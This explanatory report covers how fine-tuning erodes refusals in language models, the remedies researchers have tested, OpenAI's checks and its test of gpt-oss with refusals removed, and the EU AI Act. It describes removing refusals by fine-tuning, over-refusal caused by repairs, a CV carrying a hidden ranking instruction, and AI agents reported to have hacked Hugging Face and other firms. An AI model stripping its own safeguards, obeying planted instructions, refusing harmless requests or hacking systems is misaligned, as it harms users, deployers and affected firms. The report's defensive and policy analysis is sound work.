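If tests show that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, the deployer could in principle repeat the model's entire safety training. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, describes this as too expensive to do for every customised version. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper remedies, which change the training data, the training method or the finished model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) surveys this work and finds that most of the methods repair models after fine-tuning. It also warns that repairs can make a model less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

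### Choosing the training data

Training data that looks benign may contain dangerous advice. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* used about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors from a consultation website. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded the doctors' answers for safety, only 27.7% fell into the two safest of five grades. One doctor told a patient whose neck was swollen after a root canal not to postpone a flight, and recommended antibiotic doses without examining the patient.

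The team had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 answers more cautiously, and clinicians checked 25,000 of the rewrites to create a reference set. The other 20,000 went into a candidate pool, along with 5,000 of the riskiest original answers.

A program then gave each candidate a weight and trained a model on the reference set and the weighted candidates together. If the model predicted a candidate's answer badly while learning the reference answers, that candidate lost weight. An extra term kept the weights from concentrating on a few examples. The team kept the top 80% of candidates and fine-tuned two models on them.

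The table shows the share of safe answers to 466 patient questions, and a score out of 100 for the quality of medical answers.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | Llama: quality | Qwen3-8B: safe | Qwen: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 57.3% | 15.1 | 79.8% | 30.8 |
| Random 80% | 62.9% | 14.6 | 81.8% | 31.2 |
| Selected 80% | 69.3% | 19.0 | 85.6% | 31.8 |

Dropping a fifth of the candidates at random raised Llama's safe answers by 5.6 points, even though it should leave the share of dangerous examples about the same. Using selection instead of random dropping added only another 6.4 points. The team used a single random seed, so chance may explain much of the benefit.

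The mix of data made a bigger difference. Llama answered safely 38.0% of the time when trained only on unscreened exchanges, 55.6% when half the training examples came from the reference set and selected candidates, and 74.7% when all of them did. The medical quality scores were 19.9, 21.3 and 19.8 respectively, so cleaner data hardly reduced quality.

The method also needs little computing, at 7.3 hours on one graphics card for Llama, but it needs much more of the clinicians' time. Reviewing 25,000 answers three times means 75,000 readings, which would take 1,250 hours at a minute each.

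The paper gives no scores for the original models, so it can't show how much of their safety remained. Its test also measures careful answers to patients more than refusals of malicious requests.

### Limiting what training changes

Alssum and colleagues borrowed methods from continual learning, which tries to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. Their most reliable method, dark experience replay (DER), stores some harmful requests, the correct refusals and the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it minimises

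task loss + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²,

averaged over the examples, where λ sets how strongly the model must stick to its old behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalises changes to the weights that matter most for refusals. Learning without forgetting needs no stored refusals, because it keeps the model's activations on the customer's own data close to the original ones.

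The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training on harmless maths or programming data.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

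Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals unusually severely here. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on maths data left them mostly intact. Alssum and colleagues started with a raw model and did their own safety training on 10,000 examples, so its refusals may have been easier to lose than a commercial chat model's. Their results show that replay can prevent a large loss of refusals, but not how much it would help a typical deployer.

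The team also tested fine-tuning data that was partly harmful. With 10% harmful examples, attacks succeeded 77–87% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 2–6% of the time with DER. With 30% harmful examples in the maths data, the rate was still only 4.8% with DER but reached 59.9% with learning without forgetting. The harmful examples weren't designed to defeat these methods, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

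DER's main drawback is false refusals. After training on the 10% harmful data, models protected by DER refused 9–16% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 1% is a poor baseline because those models would answer almost anything. Without a rate for the models before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether DER added false refusals or preserved existing ones.

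The method assumes that the provider does the fine-tuning and has the original safety data, but it needs little of that data. The attack success rate was 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250. A deployer that has the weights could instead write its own harmful requests and record the original model's scores. The study didn't test such substitutes; its stored examples came from the same public dataset as its safety training.

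### Protecting the refusal directions

*RefusalGuard* restricts only changes in the directions linked to refusals. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations, minimising

task loss + λ × ‖P(h′ − h)‖²,

where h is the activations before an edit, h′ is the activations after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies in the original model's refusal directions. Edits in other directions carry no penalty.

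When researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions with ordinary low-rank adapters, attacks succeeded 33–38% of the time across three tests. With RefusalGuard, they succeeded 4–5% of the time, but accuracy on the exam questions fell from 79.2% to 77.5%. Performance also fell by about two points for maths and general instructions.

Setting λ to zero removes only the penalty, so comparing it with other values isolates the penalty's effect. The attack success rate was 41% without the penalty, 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5. The task score also fell, from 78.1% without the penalty to 77.2% with λ = 0.1 and 74.9% with λ = 0.5.

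The team also trained five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on ten harmful examples. RefusalGuard kept attack success below 7%, compared with 68–79% for ordinary adapters, but maths accuracy was 9–10 points lower. The protection therefore lowers accuracy much more when the training data is harmful.

The benefit for ordinary customisation may be smaller than these figures suggest. The paper reports attack success rates of 34–39% for Llama-3.1-8B after adapter training on the GSM8K maths problems, but in Cao and colleagues' experiments the same data did not weaken this model's refusals. Although the tests and training settings differed, a remedy would do little for a company whose training barely weakens refusals. The paper also does not test for false refusals, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing too much.

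These methods help a deployer that wants to keep refusals, but they can't stop someone with the weights from removing them, because that person can leave out both the penalty and DER's stored refusals.

### Changing the training objective

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives using the same data and adapter settings. Besides ordinary supervised fine-tuning, three are most relevant here:

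- **KL-regularised fine-tuning** adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from the original model's.
- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines ordinary fine-tuning with a term that favours safe answers over unsafe ones.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction asking for bad behaviour, such as faulty reasoning, to half the training prompts. The aim is for the model to associate that behaviour with the instruction, so that it doesn't appear without it.

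The team tested each model against five public jailbreaks. The training objectives gave similar attack success rates with up to 50,000 tokens of training data. From about 200,000 tokens, the rate rose fastest with ordinary fine-tuning and more slowly with ORPO and KL-regularisation. Even the largest budget, 800,000 tokens, would be only 4,000 examples at 200 tokens each.

At that budget, Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths had an attack success rate of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. ORPO's slight safety advantage came with much lower maths accuracy, 60.0% compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

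The paper's averages are weaker evidence that limiting change during fine-tuning protects refusals. Across all budgets and jailbreaks, the attack success rate after maths training averaged 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 6.8% for ORPO and 11.5% for KL-regularisation. If KL-regularisation did better at large budgets, it must have done worse at smaller ones or against some jailbreaks. For engineering, law and cybersecurity data, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error.

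*When Safety Routing Breaks* found that low-rank adapters reduced the early loss of refusals, as did a training method that seeks weights where small changes matter less. Both protected less as the training data grew, so a method that worked on a small sample may not protect a model fine-tuned on a large dataset.

### Repairing a finished model

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, add the original model's refusal direction to the fine-tuned model's weights. Their method, SPECTRA, changes a table of weights W to

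W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·Π·W,

where r is the refusal direction, rᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row, and α sets the strength. Π keeps the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests. If the old output was h, the new one is h + βr, with β = α·rᵀΠh. The push towards refusal should therefore be strong for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones.

The team tested SPECTRA on publicly available medical, legal and financial models. The table gives attack success rates for harmful requests in each model's field and for an automated jailbreak with access to the weights.

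| Fine-tuned model | Field requests: before | After repair | Automated jailbreak: before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B, legal | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B, financial | 8.5% | 7.1% | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, financial | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% |

The repair worked much better on Gemma than on Llama. On field requests, the repaired financial Llama model gave two fewer harmful answers out of 142. All three Llama models already refused every plain request in a general test of 100 harmful prompts, so they had no refusals of that kind to restore. The team tuned the strength of the repair for each model, and a deployer would have to do the same.

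Scores on medical tests stayed the same, and scores on legal and financial tests moved by about three points or less. The largest loss of general ability was in the financial Gemma model, which dropped five points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

False refusals rose by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 1.3 points in the worst case, compared with 7.5 to 94 points for five competing methods. But the test used 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, few of which are likely to resemble a harmful request, so it is weak evidence of whether a repaired medical model would still answer a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose.

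Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently adaptive attack could probably get past the repair. To apply the repair, a deployer needs the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, but not the provider's safety data, because public lists of harmful and harmless requests are enough to find the refusal direction.

*HyperSafe* (2026) generates a small safety classifier for each fine-tuned model, based on how fine-tuning changed the model's activations. The classifier sends harmful requests to a refusal, and the model's weights stay unchanged. On unseen fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. Unlike a general-purpose guard model, the method needs access to the fine-tuned model's activations.

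### The relative cost of removing and restoring refusals

Restoring a model's refusals can reduce its general ability more than deliberately removing them does. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two on open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the removal methods changed the average score on four tests of general ability by about a point or less. Restoration worked only partly, and the method that generally restored the most safety notably reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ability. Gemma-2-9B kept its ability, but some attempts to restore its safety made it less safe.

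Repeatedly removing and restoring refusals further reduced the models' abilities. A deployer who doubts the history of a downloaded version therefore has a reason to go back to the original model instead of repairing the download.

Accidental damage can be much easier to reverse, as the quick recovery in *When Safety Routing Breaks* showed. That study didn't involve an attacker trying to remove refusals, so the two results don't conflict.

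### Which remedies a deployer can use

The table compares how far researchers tested the main remedies and what each one requires.

| Remedy | Largest model tested | Deliberate attacks tested | False refusals | Provider's safety data | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | 8 billion | None | No separate test | Not needed | Weights for selection; training data for rewriting |
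| Dark experience replay | 7 billion | Harmful training data | 9–16% | Assumed; substitutes untested | Weights and training method |
| RefusalGuard | 14 billion | Harmful training data | Not tested | Not needed | Weights |
| ORPO | 9 billion | Public jailbreaks | Not tested | Not needed, but requires safe and unsafe answers | Training method |
| SPECTRA | 9 billion | Automated jailbreaks | Up 0.2 points | Not needed | Original and fine-tuned weights |

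Customers of a hosted model can't use RefusalGuard, SPECTRA or HyperSafe, because the provider doesn't share the model's weights and activations. They can't use DER either, because it changes the training process and needs the model's full scores for each token.

Customers can still change the data they upload. A hospital, for example, could rewrite risky answers before training, and inoculation prompting requires only edits to the prompts. Customers could also mix in examples of refusals. Alssum and colleagues tested a method of this kind on data that was 10% harmful, with safety examples equal to about 5% of the task data. Attack success fell from 77–87% to 6–7%, and task scores dropped by a point at most. The team didn't report how often this method caused false refusals, so a customer would need to test for them. The added examples contain harmful requests, so a provider's screening of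 training data might reject them.

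## How OpenAI handles fine-tuning of hosted and open-weight models

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can't use most of these remedies, so they depend on the provider's own checks. OpenAI still lets some customers fine-tune older models on its servers, where it can run such checks. In August 2025 it also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can fine-tune these without OpenAI's knowledge, so it can't apply the same checks to them.

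### Checks on hosted models

OpenAI screens the data that customers upload and rejects some files as unsafe. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, its guide for developers, mentions automated screening. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer wrote that a rejected file contained nothing prohibited and that OpenAI hadn't explained what triggers such blocks. Another complained that the service might accept a dataset and then block it a month later. A few complaints can't show how often the screening is wrong, but they suggest that customers have trouble correcting its mistakes.

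OpenAI tests each customer's fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and instructions for illegal acts. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many examples in a category fail. It then tells the customer which categories failed, so the customer can change the training data and try again.

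The guide doesn't give the thresholds. A pass shows that the model met OpenAI's minimum, but it may still refuse less reliably than the original did. None of the categories is specific to medicine or law, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests.

The result can also depend on when the customer trains. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed the checks although an earlier one, trained with the same data, seed and settings, had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In another case, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, training finished, but an internal error in the safety test made the whole job fail. Failing the job is the right design for a control, because the alternative was to release an untested model.

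Even if these checks were reliable, they would miss some deliberate misuse, because the training data and the finished model can both look harmless when a provider examines them piece by piece (*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, 2025).

OpenAI also monitors models in use. For GPT-5, it sorts requests by risk and warns an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk ones. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. Deployers can attach an anonymous identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. But the supervised fine-tuning guide lists only GPT-4.1 models, so the monitoring described for GPT-5 may not cover a deployer's fine-tuned model.

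### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, along with all models fine-tuned from them |

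A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on January 5 could use the resulting model for nine days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep an old model running on dedicated capacity, but it recommends moving to GPT-6 Luna. Customers who move will have to use prompts to get the behaviour they want, and their old safety tests won't apply to the new model. OpenAI also plans to shut down Evals, its testing tool, on November 30, so these customers will need another product to run the new tests.

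In January 2024, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that letting customers fine-tune hosted models brings their risk much closer to that of open models. Closing the fine-tuning service removes that risk from OpenAI's hosted models, but a company that still wants to change a model's weights must use another provider or download an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. If it downloads one, nobody else will check its data or block a bad result, and it may take on legal duties.

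### Testing gpt-oss without its refusals

Providers had often supported open-weight releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which attackers can change. They assumed that someone would remove the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, and tested what it could do without them.

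The imagined attacker had technical experts, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's best internal methods for reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology. They trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a computer system or program.

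OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The researchers compared their biology version with human experts and with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level.

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Worse |
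| Tacit Knowledge | Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 63% (top-fifth expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Worse |

Removing refusals greatly raised the score on the first test, where the released model had scored zero because it declined to answer. It had no effect on the cybersecurity tests, where the released model never refused. Training on the puzzles improved the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it about three points below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without help. The models failed mostly because they managed time poorly, mishandled tools and gave up too soon, and extra cybersecurity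 training did little to fix these problems.

Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be feasible for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

The team also tested whether gpt-oss would make open-weight models as a group more dangerous. It compared the biology version with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and on most tests at least one of them scored about as well. The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team didn't give the other models the same extra training. But the result also depended on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology,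 had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) relies on the two newer models to conclude that the release wouldn't significantly advance the field.

### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty lab procedures and created TroubleshootingBench.

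The most serious objection concerned the threshold for High. METR (2025) notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The claim that o3 was below High, and that a weaker gpt-oss must be too, therefore depended heavily on one test. When METR asked what score would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

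One reviewer urgently recommended removing ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying its removal would leave a major gap. Without ProtocolQA, the new TroubleshootingBench would have been the only test on which o3 fell short of experts. The version of TroubleshootingBench used to compare models with people has 52 questions, so a score near the 36.4% threshold has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. These tests are reasonable evidence that gpt-oss was worse than experts at practical laboratory work, but they can't show precisely how far it was from being dangerous.

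The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says its conclusions didn't change, but that it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

METR also points out that OpenAI's threat model left out attackers who build on someone else's legitimate customisation. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its research and publish the result, giving attackers a more capable starting point.

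### From "it will refuse" to "it can't do enough harm"

OpenAI argues for releasing a model on the grounds that even the most dangerous version an attacker could realistically make would be too weak to help much with a severe attack. It accepts that refusals will disappear, since anyone with the weights can remove them. In an auditor's terms, OpenAI is relying on the risk itself being low rather than on refusals as a control.

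This is a better argument for an open-weight model, but it is harder to prove. It requires an upper limit on what the model can do, and a test gives only a lower limit, because it shows what the model achieved with one team's training and tools. OpenAI's use of its own best methods narrows the gap between the two, since few attackers could match them in 2025. Wallace and colleagues still acknowledge that better data, more elaborate tools or further training on biology texts might have produced a stronger model. The weights also stay available as data, tools and training improve, so an attacker in 2028 could use better methods than those of 2025.

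The argument also covers only harms that require more skill than the model has. Writing a convincing scam takes much less skill than creating a biological weapon, so an open-weight model's refusals still matter for fraud or harassment. Even at release, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers in about 31% of the conversations involving nonviolent crime in a difficult, realistic test set.

Deployers can add instructions in the system prompt, but gpt-oss follows them less reliably than o4-mini, a comparable hosted model. In one test, users got gpt-oss-120b to override such an instruction 22% of the time and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 36% of the time, compared with 8% for o4-mini. OpenAI says some companies will need to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models.

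### Stronger open-weight models in 2026

The capability argument probably no longer holds for the strongest open-weight models of 2026, or soon won't. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology as a precaution. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models six to twelve months behind hosted ones. If that lag also applies to biology, open-weight models reached ChatGPT Agent's level between January and July 2026.

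The gap in cybersecurity is smaller; AISI estimates it at four to seven months. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so at that pace open models would have matched its hacking abilities between August and November. These dates are extrapolations and don't show that any particular model has crossed a threshold. But a provider releasing a leading model can no longer assume that its capability is probably low and would have to demonstrate this with tests like OpenAI's.

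A provider whose model fails such tests could still argue that similar models are already available. That may be true of each release, but the same argument could justify a series of releases that together are dangerous. If every new model scored only three points higher than the best existing one, ten releases would add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say providers should also consider the total risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

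O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer are consistently enough for attackers to undo existing safeguards added after pretraining. Releasing a model in stages, as the provider of GLM-5.3 did, only delays the problem.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tried to build a model for which the capability argument holds. If a model's training data leaves out a dangerous subject, there is no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back, and an attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning.

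The team filtered the pretraining data in two steps. First, a program searched for terms associated with biological threats and let through any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then decided which of the remaining documents to remove. This filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the collection.

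The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on fairly harmless biology related to biological threats. When the questions didn't show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text like what they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't change what the filtered models knew about the dangerous subjects, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. For a deployer that fine-tunes on its own data, filtering is therefore much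 more durable than training a model to suppress what it knows.

It is less clear whether 10,000 steps would stop a serious attacker. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics chips. At a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, that is about $100, roughly one ten-thousandth of the smallest budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that training for longer would cost little more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since their harmless substitute dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create. An attacker would need experts to assemble a more dangerous dataset, though nobody has established how large it would have to be.

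OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half as much of several biology datasets as usual, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI hadn't made this cut. This doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* result, because halving the amount of general biology leaves plenty to learn from, while *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly all the material on a narrower subject. OpenAI also filtered out hazardous material, but its comparison with o4-mini doesn't measure the effect of that filtering.

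The filtered models were also small and not very capable. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed easily guessed questions before making comparisons, but results from a model that scored so low are weak evidence about one that can reason about biology from general principles. Nobody has shown publicly that filtering works as well on the largest open-weight models.

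Filtering also can't prevent a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little to a search engine if the information is easy to find. It could add more if it helped a novice understand and combine difficult sources, but their multiple-choice questions didn't test this.

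Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. It seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. In other projects, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. If a hospital connected a filtered model to its toxicology library, the model would regain much of the missing knowledge, and the hospital would still need another way to control who could ask for it.

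## How the EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers

A company that fine-tunes a model can take on legal duties under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that offer a model or an AI product there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the Commission's guidelines extend this coverage to models offered only through a programming interface, as most hosted models are.

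The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and a system is a product built with one, such as a chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants. The model provider is the company that trained the model. The system provider is whoever develops the product and sells it or puts it to use under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that "putting into service" includes a company's own use. A company that builds a tool on someone else's model and uses it in-house can therefore be both its provider and its deployer.

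### Which duties apply now

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk because of their purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | August 2, 2025 |
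| Providers of models with systemic risk | Also evaluation and adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2, 2025 |
| Providers and deployers of chatbots and content generators | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, marking or labelling generated content | August 2, 2026 |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring, education or credit | Testing, documentation, logs, human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
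| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | The same | August 2, 2028 |

Some guidance is out of date. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Act requires adversarial testing of these models, which is the closest it comes to requiring the jailbreak tests that AISI and FAR.AI carry out.

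Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for models by evaluating a model, restricting its access to the EU market, and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and three other firms. In early December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations within weeks, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

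### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally presumes this if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Fine-tuning that weakens refusals uses far less compute than the threshold, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens, so the threshold for a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be about 5 trillion. Cao and colleagues weakened refusals with 1,600 examples, which come to 320,000 tokens if each example has 200. A company could repeat that training more than 15 million times before reaching the threshold.

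The Commission set the threshold high to spare companies that make only a small modification, which a spokesperson said "should not be unduly burdened" in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A high threshold makes sense for duties such as copyright policies, which fine-tuning on a few thousand examples hardly affects. But the compute a company used to train a model doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed.

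The guidelines' broader underlying test is whether there was a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, judged case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Someone who deliberately stripped the refusals from a very capable open-weight model might meet that test with little compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that ordinary fine-tuning would not make someone a provider, since it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold.

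*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify modifications by type instead. They count fine-tuning with minor adjustments as insubstantial, and reinforcement learning from human feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. This would cover deliberate attempts to remove refusals, but it might miss a company that weakened them by accident when training a model on a few thousand customer-service transcripts.

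Responsibility for a system doesn't depend on compute. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on an existing high-risk system
- substantially modifies one that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

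A modification is substantial if it wasn't planned for in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that some deployers might adapt a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning so they can argue the change wasn't substantial, even if the effect is the same.

### A tool for screening job applicants

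Suppose a private company fine-tunes a hosted model on its past hiring decisions and uses it to rank applicants. The training is far below the one-third threshold, so the original provider remains responsible for the model. But the company has built a system for hiring, a high-risk use, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. It would have both roles even if it had only written a prompt. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, but a company would struggle to show this for a tool that ranks applicants.

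From December 2, 2027, its main duties would be:

| Subject | As provider | As deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system, declare its accuracy and assess whether it meets the rules | Monitor it in use |
| Robustness | Make it resilient to errors, faults and attacks | Suspend it and alert the authorities if it may pose a risk |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
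| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Information | Write instructions for use | Tell applicants, affected workers and workers' representatives |

The company would assess its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only listed high-risk use where outside assessors currently have a role. Auditors give a self-assessment less weight than an independent test. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists records that could support the self-assessment, including documented error rates and robustness test reports.

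The robustness rules cover adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first, so the company should test for this. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure the accuracy a company declares.

Retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification if the company planned for it in the original assessment. A company could therefore retrain every month without a new assessment, even though each run can affect refusals differently. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* argues that the declared accuracy should describe the training recipe, because test results for one version don't describe the next.

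The company may not control some logs, such as the model provider's records of blocked requests. The duty to keep logs doesn't cover logs outside the company's control, so the company might be unable to reconstruct why the system failed to answer.

The company could also delay most of these duties by starting to use the tool before December 2, 2027. They would then apply only once the company significantly changes the tool's design. Replacing the underlying model would probably count, and a company using a hosted model may have to do that when the provider retires the model.

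### The same model in a low-risk product

If the company uses the same fine-tuned model only for a chatbot that tells job seekers about office locations and application deadlines, the chatbot isn't high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate anyone.

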